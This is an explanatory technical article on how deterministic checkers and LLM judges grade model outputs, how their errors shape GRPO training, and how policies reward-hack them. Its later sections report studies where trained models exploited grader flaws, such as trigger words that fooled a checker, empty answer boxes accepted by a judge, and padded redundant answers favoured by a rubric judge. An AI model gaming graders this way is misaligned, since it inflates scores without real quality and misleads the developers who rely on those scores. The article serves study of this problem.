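# Deterministic checks and LLM judges as graders: reward hacking, score shifts and the choice of grader

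## What a grader is and how its verdict becomes a reward

A grader is anything that turns an AI model's output into a score. Developers of large language models (LLMs) use graders to evaluate models and to train them with reinforcement learning. In an evaluation, the score measures how well a model does a set of tasks. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training in which a model makes many attempts and shifts towards those that scored well. Researchers call the score used in this training the reward, and the model being trained the policy.

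Some graders are deterministic checks, programs that return the same verdict for the same output, such as a comparison with a known answer, an assertion about a file or database, or a unit test. Others are LLM judges, language models prompted or trained to grade another model's output. People also grade, and developers use their verdicts to calibrate the automatic graders, but people are too slow and expensive to grade the millions of attempts in a large training run. Nearly all rewards therefore come from deterministic checks or LLM judges, both of which make mistakes.

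### One task, five graders

Suppose a user asks an agent (a language model that can call software tools) to correct a customer's postcode in a company database and then report what it did. At least five graders could score the attempt, each using different evidence.

A database assertion queries the record after the agent has finished and compares the stored postcode with the right one. This is an execution-based check, because it inspects the state the agent left behind instead of the agent's text. An agent that fixes the record but describes the fix wrongly in its report therefore still passes. An agent that also damages a neighbouring record passes too, unless the assertion checks the other rows.

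A text match searches the report for the new postcode and has no access to the database. An agent that writes the right postcode but changes nothing will therefore pass, and an agent that does the job but leaves out the space in the postcode may fail.

A reference-based judge gets the report and the correct answer and decides whether they agree. Missing spaces and paraphrases matter much less here. But if the report is the only evidence in the prompt, this judge can't tell a confident false claim from a true one.

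A rubric judge scores the report against weighted criteria specific to this task. The report should name the customer, give the old and new postcodes, and list any step that failed. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted marks make up the score. The score now reflects clarity and completeness, which an assertion on a database row can't check. The judge still can't verify that the new postcode is in the database.

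A pairwise judge reads the reports of two attempts and picks the better one. Its verdict ranks the attempts but doesn't measure how good either one is, so one wins even if neither agent touched the database.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, distinguishes between an attempt's transcript and its outcome, which is also what separates the database assertion from the other graders. The transcript is the complete record of the attempt, including the tool calls and the closing message, and the outcome is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A developer can give an LLM judge more evidence of the outcome by pasting the tool calls, or the database row itself, into its prompt. What a grader misses therefore depends on what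 its designer gives it as well as on its type.

Developers often use several graders at once. In Anthropic's example of an agent that handles a refund, a state check confirms that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, a rubric covers empathy and clarity, and a third grader checks that the tool calls include an identity check and a refund of no more than 100. A developer can require the agent to pass every grader, or add up the scores and set a threshold.

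### From a verdict to a number, and how the number can be wrong

An assertion gives a one or a zero directly, but a judge writes text that a program has to turn into a number. NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge*, a tutorial for the company's reinforcement-learning library NeMo Gym, shows the usual way to do this. The example trains a policy to stop refusing harmless requests, such as how to kill a Linux process. The judge reads the request and the response, writes an analysis, and ends with one of two fixed labels, for complied or refused. A parser then finds the first label in the text and gives a reward of 1.0 for complied or 0.0 for refused. If the parser finds neither label, or if the call to the judge fails, the reward is 0.5. The parser is itself a small deterministic check and can introduce its own errors. NVIDIA lists intermittent parsing failures with judges whose reasoning text gets mixed in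 with the verdict.

If a grader either accepts or rejects each output, its errors can be described by two rates. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. For example, if 40 of 100 attempts are correct, and the grader rejects 4 of those and accepts 6 of the wrong ones, both rates are 10% (4 of 40 and 6 of 60). The measured success rate is 42%, close to the true 40%, although ten attempts are marked incorrectly. This would barely affect an evaluation that reports only the total, but training uses the individual marks, including the ten incorrect ones.

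Both rates depend on a definition of "correct", which can be hard to settle. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem from the customer-service benchmark τ2-bench. The model failed the evaluation as written but, in Anthropic's view, served the user better than the expected solution. That failure is a false negative if the standard is the user's interest, but an airline might not accept that standard.

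### How GRPO uses the reward

Many training experiments on graders use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning by the company DeepSeek. For each question, GRPO goes through five steps.

1. The policy writes a group of *G* answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64; later work often uses 16.
2. The grader scores every answer, which gives the rewards *r*₁ to *r*<sub>G</sub>.
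3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This yields the advantage of each answer.
5. It updates the policy so that the tokens (the word fragments from which the model builds text) of answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

The advantage of answer *i* is

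$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

To restrain changes to the policy, a clipping rule limits how much changing a token's probability in one update can improve the training objective, and a penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of itself.

If the grader accepts 4 of the 16 answers in a group, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. An accepted answer therefore gets a larger advantage on a hard question than on an easy one. If the grader accepts 12 of the 16, each accepted answer gets only about +0.58. If it accepts all 16 or none, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group doesn't push the model in either direction.

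The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which is trained to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for using the group's mean reward as the baseline instead. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds to the memory and computation needed, and it is hard to train well when only the last token of an answer receives a reward.

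Under this design, only reward differences within a group count, so a grader that inflates rewards changes what the policy learns only if it inflates some answers' rewards more than others in the same group.

### Why training strains a grader more than evaluation does

In an ordinary evaluation, the outputs haven't been selected for scoring well with the grader, so the grader's flaws affect the result only as often as outputs happen to trigger them. (Developers who choose among many versions of a model by their score on one benchmark do apply some selection, but it is mild.) Training searches for outputs that score well. The policy produces varied outputs, the grader scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more common, whatever earned them the score. If one wrong answer in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the judge accept it, an evaluation score barely changes. But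 if the phrase comes up a few times in training, the policy will produce it more often, which gives later updates more chances to reinforce it.

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That makes about 5.3 million graded answers, which gives an idea of the pressure on the grader.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on rubric rewards, then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a strong 2026 model, compare its answers to research questions with those of the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs. Yet only 0 to 1% of those preferred answers passed a criterion against redundancy, compared with 35 to 42% for the untrained model. The trained model's answers did cover more of what the questions called for, raising a coverage score from 51.8 to 62.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro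 judged the extra completeness worth the length, but a second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, did not. Whether the trained answers are worse overall is debatable, but probably nobody wanted nearly all of them to be redundant.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. Formal definitions vary in how much damage they require. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the true reward from a proxy, the imperfect substitute used in training. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is very strict. When every possible policy is allowed, including those that act at random, a proxy that doesn't rank all policies the same way as the true reward can meet it only if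 one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training.

By that standard practically every grader is hackable, though the theorem leaves open whether a policy will learn to exploit it in a given training run. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as optimisation that leaves a policy with less true reward than the base policy it is compared with. In its traffic example, the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Self-driving cars learn to block a motorway's entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while cars on the ramps stand still, and the result is worse than ordinary human driving. This definition is easier to test, but it leaves out a policy whose reward climbs while its real quality stays flat. The broader definition includes that case, which matters to anyone who treats rising reward as evidence of progress.

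### From learned reward models to rules

Before 2025, the usual reward for language models came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a neural network (the reward model) to predict which answer people would prefer, and the policy trains against the network's score. Such reward models tend to learn superficial features of the preferred answers, such as length and formatting. The first GRPO experiments used a learned reward model, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may no longer suffice once the policy has changed. It therefore explores continually retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs, with a tenth of the earlier data mixed in.

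A year later, DeepSeek took a different course and trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, code and logic with only rule-based rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer, which the model had to put in a fixed place such as a box, matched the known solution, or on whether the model's program compiled and passed test cases. A format reward of equal weight depended on whether the model placed its reasoning between set tags. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the team avoided neural reward models because it had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes more computation and complicates the process. With the rule-based rewards, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

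DeepSeek-R1's training also used learned rewards, because the finished model had to be helpful and harmless in ordinary conversation. To build the helpfulness reward model, the team had an earlier DeepSeek model judge each pair of answers four times with the order randomly assigned. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across 66,000 pairs. Reward hacking still appeared. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The team therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning. Because the published curve is for a helpfulness reward model, it supports the decision about mathematics only indirectly, but it does show that removing two known biases, order and length, was not enough to prevent reward hacking.

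### The return of model graders

Rules need a checkable answer, and many requests to a language model don't have one. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which it is hard to build a reliable reward. Model graders had stayed in some use. Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, already used written principles to guide a model's feedback on other outputs. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes a slow move to rubrics with no single origin, in which judge prompts grew more detailed until they amounted to checklists.

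*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) brought such checklists into GRPO for medicine and science. For each question, a strong model used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items, and a judge then graded 16 responses against that rubric. In the paper's notation, a rule-based reward is a rubric with one criterion that a program checks. The two approaches can therefore share the same training setup and differ only in whether a program or a judge decides that a criterion is met.

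*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) tabulates 19 methods, some of them for agents, images or audio; eight use GRPO and a ninth extends it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rule-based verifiers and test cases to grade tasks that are easy to verify, still under GRPO, and a model working from rubrics to grade the rest. DeepSeek has given up the older kind of reward model, which outputs only a number. The policy itself now acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. The company credits this arrangement with "highly robust scoring". Because the grader and the model it grades are now the same network, each update to the policy also changes the judge.

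## Which grading errors cancel out and which steer training

A grader's two error rates determine how its scores relate to true accuracy. Let *a* be the false negative rate, *b* the false positive rate, and *p* the share of a system's outputs that are correct. The grader accepts a share 1 − *a* of the correct outputs and a share *b* of the wrong ones, so the measured score *m* is

$$m = (1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p) = b + (1-a-b)\,p$$

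In the earlier example of 100 attempts, with 40 correct and both error rates at 10%, this gives 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42, which matches the count.

The score is a linear function of true accuracy. A system that gets everything wrong still scores *b*, and each extra point of accuracy adds 1 − *a* − *b* points. If *a* and *b* are the same for every system, better systems score higher when *a* + *b* is below 1 and lower when it is above 1. When *a* + *b* equals 1, as when the grader tosses a coin, every system scores *b*. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning, writes the slope 1 − *a* − *b* as *J*, which statisticians call Youden's index.

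### When the ranking survives

Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and system B 50%. A lenient judge rejects 2% of correct outputs and accepts 20% of wrong ones. A strict checker rejects 14% of correct outputs and accepts 1% of wrong ones.

| Grader | Score of A | Score of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Lenient judge (*a* = 0.02, *b* = 0.20) | 0.668 | 0.590 | 0.078 |
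| Strict checker (*a* = 0.14, *b* = 0.01) | 0.520 | 0.435 | 0.085 |
| Lenient judge, with *b* = 0.45 for B only | 0.668 | 0.715 | −0.047 |

The lenient judge and the strict checker both rank A first, but their scores differ widely. The lenient judge scores B higher than the strict checker scores A, so comparing scores across graders is misleading unless a developer first converts them to true accuracy. Both graders also shrink A's lead. To detect the smaller lead with the same confidence, a developer needs roughly 55% more test questions with the lenient judge and 40% more with the strict checker.

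In the last row, B writes in a style that the judge favours, and the judge accepts 45% of its wrong outputs instead of 20%. B now scores 0.45 + 0.53 × 0.5 = 0.715 and overtakes A, although its accuracy hasn't changed. The order flips once B's false positive rate passes about 36%. This kind of leniency can raise weak systems' scores the most, because they produce more wrong outputs for the judge to accept. The judge's overall error rate wouldn't reveal the problem, since it averages over both systems.

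### What GRPO cancels

Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. Nor does multiplying every reward by the same positive number, since the division by the standard deviation removes the factor. It therefore makes no difference whether a judge marks out of five or out of ten, or gives every answer half a mark too much. (Some variants of GRPO skip the division, in which case rescaling the rewards changes the size of the updates but not their direction.)

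A lenient judge can harm training even though the score formula also consists of a shift, *b*, and a scale, 1 − *a* − *b*. The formula describes average rewards, but the policy learns from the individual rewards in each group, which are ones and zeros. A judge with a false positive rate of 20% gives some wrong answers a one and most a zero.

The table shows the effect in a group of eight answers. Like some GRPO code, it uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers. This gives slightly smaller advantages than the version in the earlier example.

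| What the grader accepts | Each accepted answer | Each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct answers, nothing else | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| Both correct answers and one wrong one | +1.21 | −0.72 |
| Only one of the two correct answers | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| One wrong answer, in a group with no correct ones | +2.47 | −0.35 |

When the grader accepts one wrong answer alongside two correct ones, all three get an advantage of +1.21. The correct answers lose a quarter of their advantage, and the wrong one rises from −0.54. Training then makes all three more probable.

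The false positive in the last row has a larger effect. Without it, all eight rewards would be zero and the group would not change the policy. With it, one wrong answer gets +2.47, the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. False positives therefore affect training most on questions that the policy can't yet answer. If a group has a single correct answer and a false negative rejects it, all eight rewards are zero and there is no update. Even a grader that accepts only 5% of wrong answers at random will accept at least one in about a third of the groups that contain eight wrong answers.

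### Random errors and errors tied to a feature

Whether these pushes do lasting harm depends on which wrong answers the grader accepts. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. In a group of eight wrong answers, each then has the same chance of being wrongly accepted, so the expected advantage of each is zero. Over many groups, the pushes mostly cancel out.

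Random errors still weaken the signal. Suppose a quarter of the answers in a large group are correct. With a perfect grader, the advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by 2.31. If the grader randomly rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, the average difference falls to about 1.57. The gap in average reward shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but the standard deviation of the rewards barely changes, so dividing by it doesn't make up for the smaller gap. The policy needs more groups to learn the same thing, and with a fixed amount of training it may end up less accurate. A penalty for moving away from the reference copy makes this worse, because the reward signal is weaker while the penalty stays the same.

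Suppose the judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it has a bold heading. It accepts 45% of wrong answers with a heading and 20% of those without one, but 98% of correct answers in both cases. Wrong answers with a heading then have a higher expected reward than those without, so the errors keep pushing the model toward using headings instead of cancelling out.

If a policy with 50% accuracy puts a heading on every answer, its average reward rises from 0.590 to 0.715, the same rise that put system B ahead of system A. To get that rise through better answers, the policy would have to increase its accuracy from 50% to 66%, which is probably much harder than learning to write a heading.

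Once every answer in a group has a heading, the heading no longer affects which answers score higher, so training stops favoring it. But nothing in the reward trains the policy to drop the heading again. Being correct also raises the expected reward by less than before, because the gap in acceptance rate between correct and wrong answers has fallen from 78 to 53 percentage points.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, make the same distinction algebraically ("verifier" is a common name for a grader). They split the expected update into two terms. The first is the update that random errors would give, which points in the right direction as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. The second is the covariance, among equally correct answers, between the grader's verdict and the change to the model that would make each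 answer more probable. This covariance is zero if the errors are random, but if the judge favours a style, it is the part of the update that trains the model towards that style.

Such steering isn't always harmful. Cai and colleagues give the example of a rule-based checker that rejects 0.028672 because it expects the equal fraction 448/15625. Training with this checker would reward fractions over decimals, which does little harm as long as the answers remain correct. Steering is harmful mainly when it rewards features that get wrong answers accepted.

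### How much random noise training tolerates

Several teams have measured the effect of random errors by training with an accurate grader and deliberately corrupting its verdicts. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the open model Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs for 374 problems, each with three unit tests. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and the reward for each program was the share of tests it passed. Before computing the reward, the team flipped some passes to failures and some failures to passes. They measured progress on 90 other problems, using the true test results.

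The team flipped test results in four patterns: single results, all results for one program, the results of one test across all 16 programs, or every result in the group. Each row below gives the true reward at the last common checkpoint with a flip rate of 10%. GLM4 9B is a second open model.

| Pattern of flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 | 0.609 |
| Training without flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
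| Every result in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for all programs | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results of one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

All four patterns have the same error rates, but flips that affected the whole group at once did less damage than most flips that affected programs separately. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two training runs, so the exact order is uncertain.

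The team studied whole-group flips most thoroughly, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each rate. The true reward, averaged over two late checkpoints, was 0.890 without flips, 0.884 at a rate of 20%, 0.870 at 30%, 0.806 at 40% and 0.355 at 50%. The paper's title is based largely on the small losses up to 30%. These losses are uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 percentage points to a gain of 1.8.

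Whole-group flips are mild because, at flip rates below 50%, they shrink the average advantage without reversing it. Flipping every result turns a reward of *r* into 1 − *r*, which changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. If this happens with probability *q*, the average advantage is 1 − 2*q* times the clean one. In the group of eight with two correct answers, a flip rate of 20% gives each correct answer +1.62 80% of the time and −1.62 otherwise, for an average of +0.97. Unlike in the second row of the earlier table, the grader never gives a wrong answer the same reward as a correct one, because it ranks the group either perfectly or exactly backwards.

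Few real graders make errors like this. The experiment also drew new flips each time a problem came up, whereas a judge that overrates a certain phrase does so every time. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test persistent blind spots, and they describe the mild effect as a property of their way of corrupting rewards, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title makes.

They also varied false positives and false negatives separately, in 25 combinations, but the design couldn't show which kind of error is worse. For each group, they decided at random whether to turn all passes into failures and, separately, whether to turn all failures into passes. If only one of these happened, all the rewards became equal and the model learned nothing about correctness from that group. If both happened, all the advantages changed sign. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the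 chances of these outcomes, so the experiment can't distinguish a strict grader from a lenient one.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compared false negatives with false positives by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with a simulated noisy checker. It used groups of eight answers per problem and five runs per setting. According to Gupta and Joshi's account, accuracy reached 20.8% with clean rewards. When *J*, the checker's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, was 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% if most errors were false negatives and 14.6% if most were false positives. At *J* = 0 the policy learned nothing, and below zero it collapsed. The modest difference between the two kinds of error is consistent with how false positives affect groups with no correct answers, where they push the policy towards a wrong answer.

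Tolerance of random noise also depends on the model. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were inverted. With clean rewards it reached 75.85%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were inverted, although *J* was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

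### Correcting for known error rates

If a grader's errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can try to correct for them. Cai and colleagues derived two such corrections and tested them on mathematics problems with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In their main simulation, they made the grader reject 20% of correct answers and accept 10% of wrong ones, regardless of content.

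The "backward" correction inverts the score formula. It replaces each observed reward *r* with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - b}{1 - a - b}$$

With these error rates, an accepted answer gets 1.286 and a rejected one gets −0.143. A correct answer is accepted 80% of the time, so the average is exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The method needs estimates of both rates, and it becomes unstable when *a* + *b* is close to 1, because it then divides by a number near zero.

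The "forward" correction needs only the false negative rate, *a*. It weights an accepted answer by *a* and a rejected one by *a* − 1, here +0.2 and −0.8. Correct answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones −0.7. The policy improves because training pushes it away from wrong answers, which makes correct ones more probable.

GRPO would cancel both corrections if a developer used the corrected values as rewards. Each correction only shifts and rescales the original reward, and the subtraction and division in GRPO's normalisation remove those changes. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalisation and use the corrected values directly as advantages, with a scale that doesn't depend on the current group. They report that both methods came close to the results of training with clean rewards.

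Without a correction, even random errors did serious damage in one of their tests. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 73.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, both before training and after training with clean rewards. After training with noisy rewards, it scored 43.9% without a correction and about 74% with either correction. The uncorrected drop is much larger than any that Plesner and colleagues saw at moderate noise levels, and the two setups differ in too many ways to say why. The result does show that training isn't always robust to random errors.

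Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on the answer's format. The grader accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, but it rejected 45% of correct answers in awkward formats, such as decimals, and only 5% of those in standard ones. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on six benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after uncorrected training, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. Both corrections helped even though they assume errors that don't depend on format. However, while the policy could change its format to have fewer correct answers rejected, no format made the grader more likely to accept a wrong answer, so the test didn't include the kind of error that encourages reward hacking.

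### Real graders as the reward

Cai and colleagues also trained with real graders, whose errors arose naturally. The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks. For the last column, a small LLM judge rechecked a tenth of the answers that the rule-based checker had rejected. The team used these rechecks to restore rewards and to estimate the false negative rate for the forward correction.

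| Policy | Untrained | Rule-based checker | LLM judge | Checker, rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 43.1 |

The LLM judge was the worse reward for every policy, and training with it left the Llama model less accurate than before. In a separate check of 500 answers, the rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. One of the answers it accepted misstated a sum and then repeated an empty answer box. A policy can write an empty box in response to any question, so this error is very different from a randomly flipped grade. But the judge also made more errors overall, so the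 training results don't show how much of the damage came from policies exploiting it.

Plesner and colleagues' work with LLM judges has a similar limitation. Instead of running the unit tests, they asked a judge to read each program and predict whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B finished with a true reward of 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its true reward peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. The rising scores and falling true reward are consistent with reward hacking, but the evidence is only suggestive because the study had one run per judge and didn't analyze what the policy had learned to write.

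### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

When grading noise is random, the experimenter sets its rate. A grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers at random still accepts about 10% at the end of training, whatever the policy does. When an error is tied to a feature of the answer, training can raise the error rate by making that feature more common. If a judge accepts any answer with a certain opening phrase, and 1% of the untrained policy's wrong answers begin with it, an audit before training would find a false positive rate of about 1%. Once every answer begins with the phrase, the rate is 100%, the slope 1 − *a* − *b* is zero, and correct answers get no more reward than wrong ones. An experiment with 20% or even 30% random noise is therefore little evidence about whether a 1% exploitable error is safe.

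In work summarised by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic tasks whose answers a program could check, and built different errors into the checker. Random errors mostly just delayed learning. A checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced final accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker instead wrongly accepted answers that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger word worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

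The size of the drop followed the product of how often the policy used the trigger before training and how much advantage an answer gained from having it. A trigger that the policy never produces can't be reinforced, however reliably it fools the grader. If a trigger is common but has a weak effect, the reward for correct answers may outweigh it. So an error that depends on the output can still do little harm in a particular training run, though a different policy might use the same trigger more often.

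A grader's average error rates don't show which features of an answer trigger errors or how often the policy produces those features. Cai and colleagues suggest checking whether superficial features of an answer predict the grader's verdict. This check is informative when the answers compared are equally correct, since good answers may also tend to look different from bad ones. A developer could take a set of wrong answers, compare the features of those the grader accepted with those it rejected, and count how often the policy already produces the features linked to acceptance. This test can only find triggers that appear in the sample, and training may generate millions of answers.

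## Errors of answer-matching rules, assertions and test suites

A deterministic check gives the same verdict every time it grades the same answer, even when that verdict is wrong. A checker that rejects "45°" because the stored answer is π/4 will reject it on every run. These repeated errors differ from the randomly flipped verdicts in Plesner and colleagues' experiments.

### How an answer matcher rejects correct answers

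An answer matcher checks a model's final answer against a stored one in three steps. First it extracts the answer from the response, for example by looking for the last boxed expression or the last number. Then it normalises both answers by removing differences that shouldn't matter, such as spaces, dollar signs and alternative commands for typesetting a fraction. Finally it compares them. The simplest comparison requires identical text. Others convert both answers to numbers and allow a small difference, or use an algebra program to test whether two expressions are equal.

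A matcher can reject a correct answer at any step. Extraction fails if the policy writes its answer outside the expected place, and normalisation fails if, for example, no rule removes a stray full stop. Comparison fails if the matcher lacks code for the conversion needed to show that two answers are equal, such as three hours to 180 minutes or the interval (0, 3] to 0 < x ≤ 3. Some equivalences also depend on the question, which most matchers don't take as input. A "45" without a unit is a correct way to write π/4 only if the question asks for an angle in degrees.

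Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often this happens. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets used for reinforcement learning and collected two model answers to each question. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled whether each of the 8,000 answers matched the stored answer. The team compared 1,000 of these labels with human labels and found close agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect).

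They then ran three widely used rule-based checkers on the answers from one strong open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was about 99% or higher for all three. Recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, was lower. (Recall is one minus the false negative rate.)

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average recall |
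|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The paper's headline figure, an average recall of 86%, matches the weakest of the three checkers. The other two reject about half as many correct answers, so the choice of library matters a good deal. One rejected answer gave the number of points where a polygon's diagonals cross as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, while the stored answer was the same quantity written as "*n* choose 4".

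A checker's false positive rate can be higher than its precision suggests. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct and a checker has a recall of 88% and a precision of 99%. It accepts 704 correct answers and about 7 of the 200 wrong ones, a false positive rate of about 3.5%. That would still be far below the rates of the LLM judges in Cai and colleagues' experiments.

Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. The Hugging Face checker's recall averaged 0.92 on answers from the study's two reasoning models, well below its level on the weaker models' answers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the hardest questions, which only strong models solve and whose answers tend to be long expressions that rules handle badly. On WebInstruct-Verified, a set of general science questions, the same checker accepted 47% of correct answers.

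A checker can reverse the ranking of two models if its false negative rate rises with model ability. Suppose it never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 2% of a weak model's correct answers and 8% of a strong model's. If the weak model is right 61% of the time and the strong one 64%, they score 59.8% and 58.9%, so the weak model ranks higher. Under GRPO, false negatives do the most harm on hard questions, where the rejected answer may be the only correct one in its group. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues also found that a policy learned more when a small LLM judge rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected.

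### Certifying errors without labels

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests answer checkers without relying on labels, which can themselves be wrong. Xin took 4,990 stored answers and rewrote each one in ways that can't change its meaning, such as adding a line break or using a different command for the same fraction. The rewritten answers are correct by construction, so any rejection is a false negative. False positives can be found by adding one to a number, which makes the answer wrong by construction, and checking whether it is still accepted.

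Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Xin used 43 kinds of rewrite to test four checkers, and collected 307,420 verdicts without asking a person or a model to judge any of them. The checkers were two configurations of Math-Verify, a string-cleaning routine from the DeepSeekMath code, and a cascade that checks for identical text, then numerical closeness, then algebraic equivalence. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle.

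| Checker | Correct rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got a verdict | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath string cleaning | 95.2% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Text, number, algebra cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

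Hugging Face had earlier reported that an evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own stored answers, and attributed this to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, the typesetting language models use for mathematics. In Xin's data, difficult mathematics causes few of the failures. For example, Math-Verify's default configuration accepts one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop. Some of the rarer failures are closer to real parsing problems. The same configuration rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets, and the string-cleaning routine rejected a quarter of the rewrites between fractions and decimals.

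Unlike the others, the cascade failed only by crashing or timing out, which it did on 12.7% of the rewrites. It judged the rest correctly. If a training program scores a crash as zero, the policy gets the same penalty as for a wrong answer. A developer would fix this in the parser, because tuning the comparison would not help.

These percentages don't estimate how many correct answers a grader would reject in a training run. Math-Verify accepted 88 to 95% of correct answers in Huang and colleagues' test, because real models don't end every answer with a stray full stop. The size of the gaps also depends on Xin's choice of answers, 2,000 of which are synthetic. Without those, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade narrowly replaces the string-cleaning routine as the grader with the highest rate. The method can also only test rewrites that are correct whatever the question.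 Whether 45 is a correct way to write π/4 depends on the question, so the method misses some of the context-dependent errors that Huang and colleagues found.

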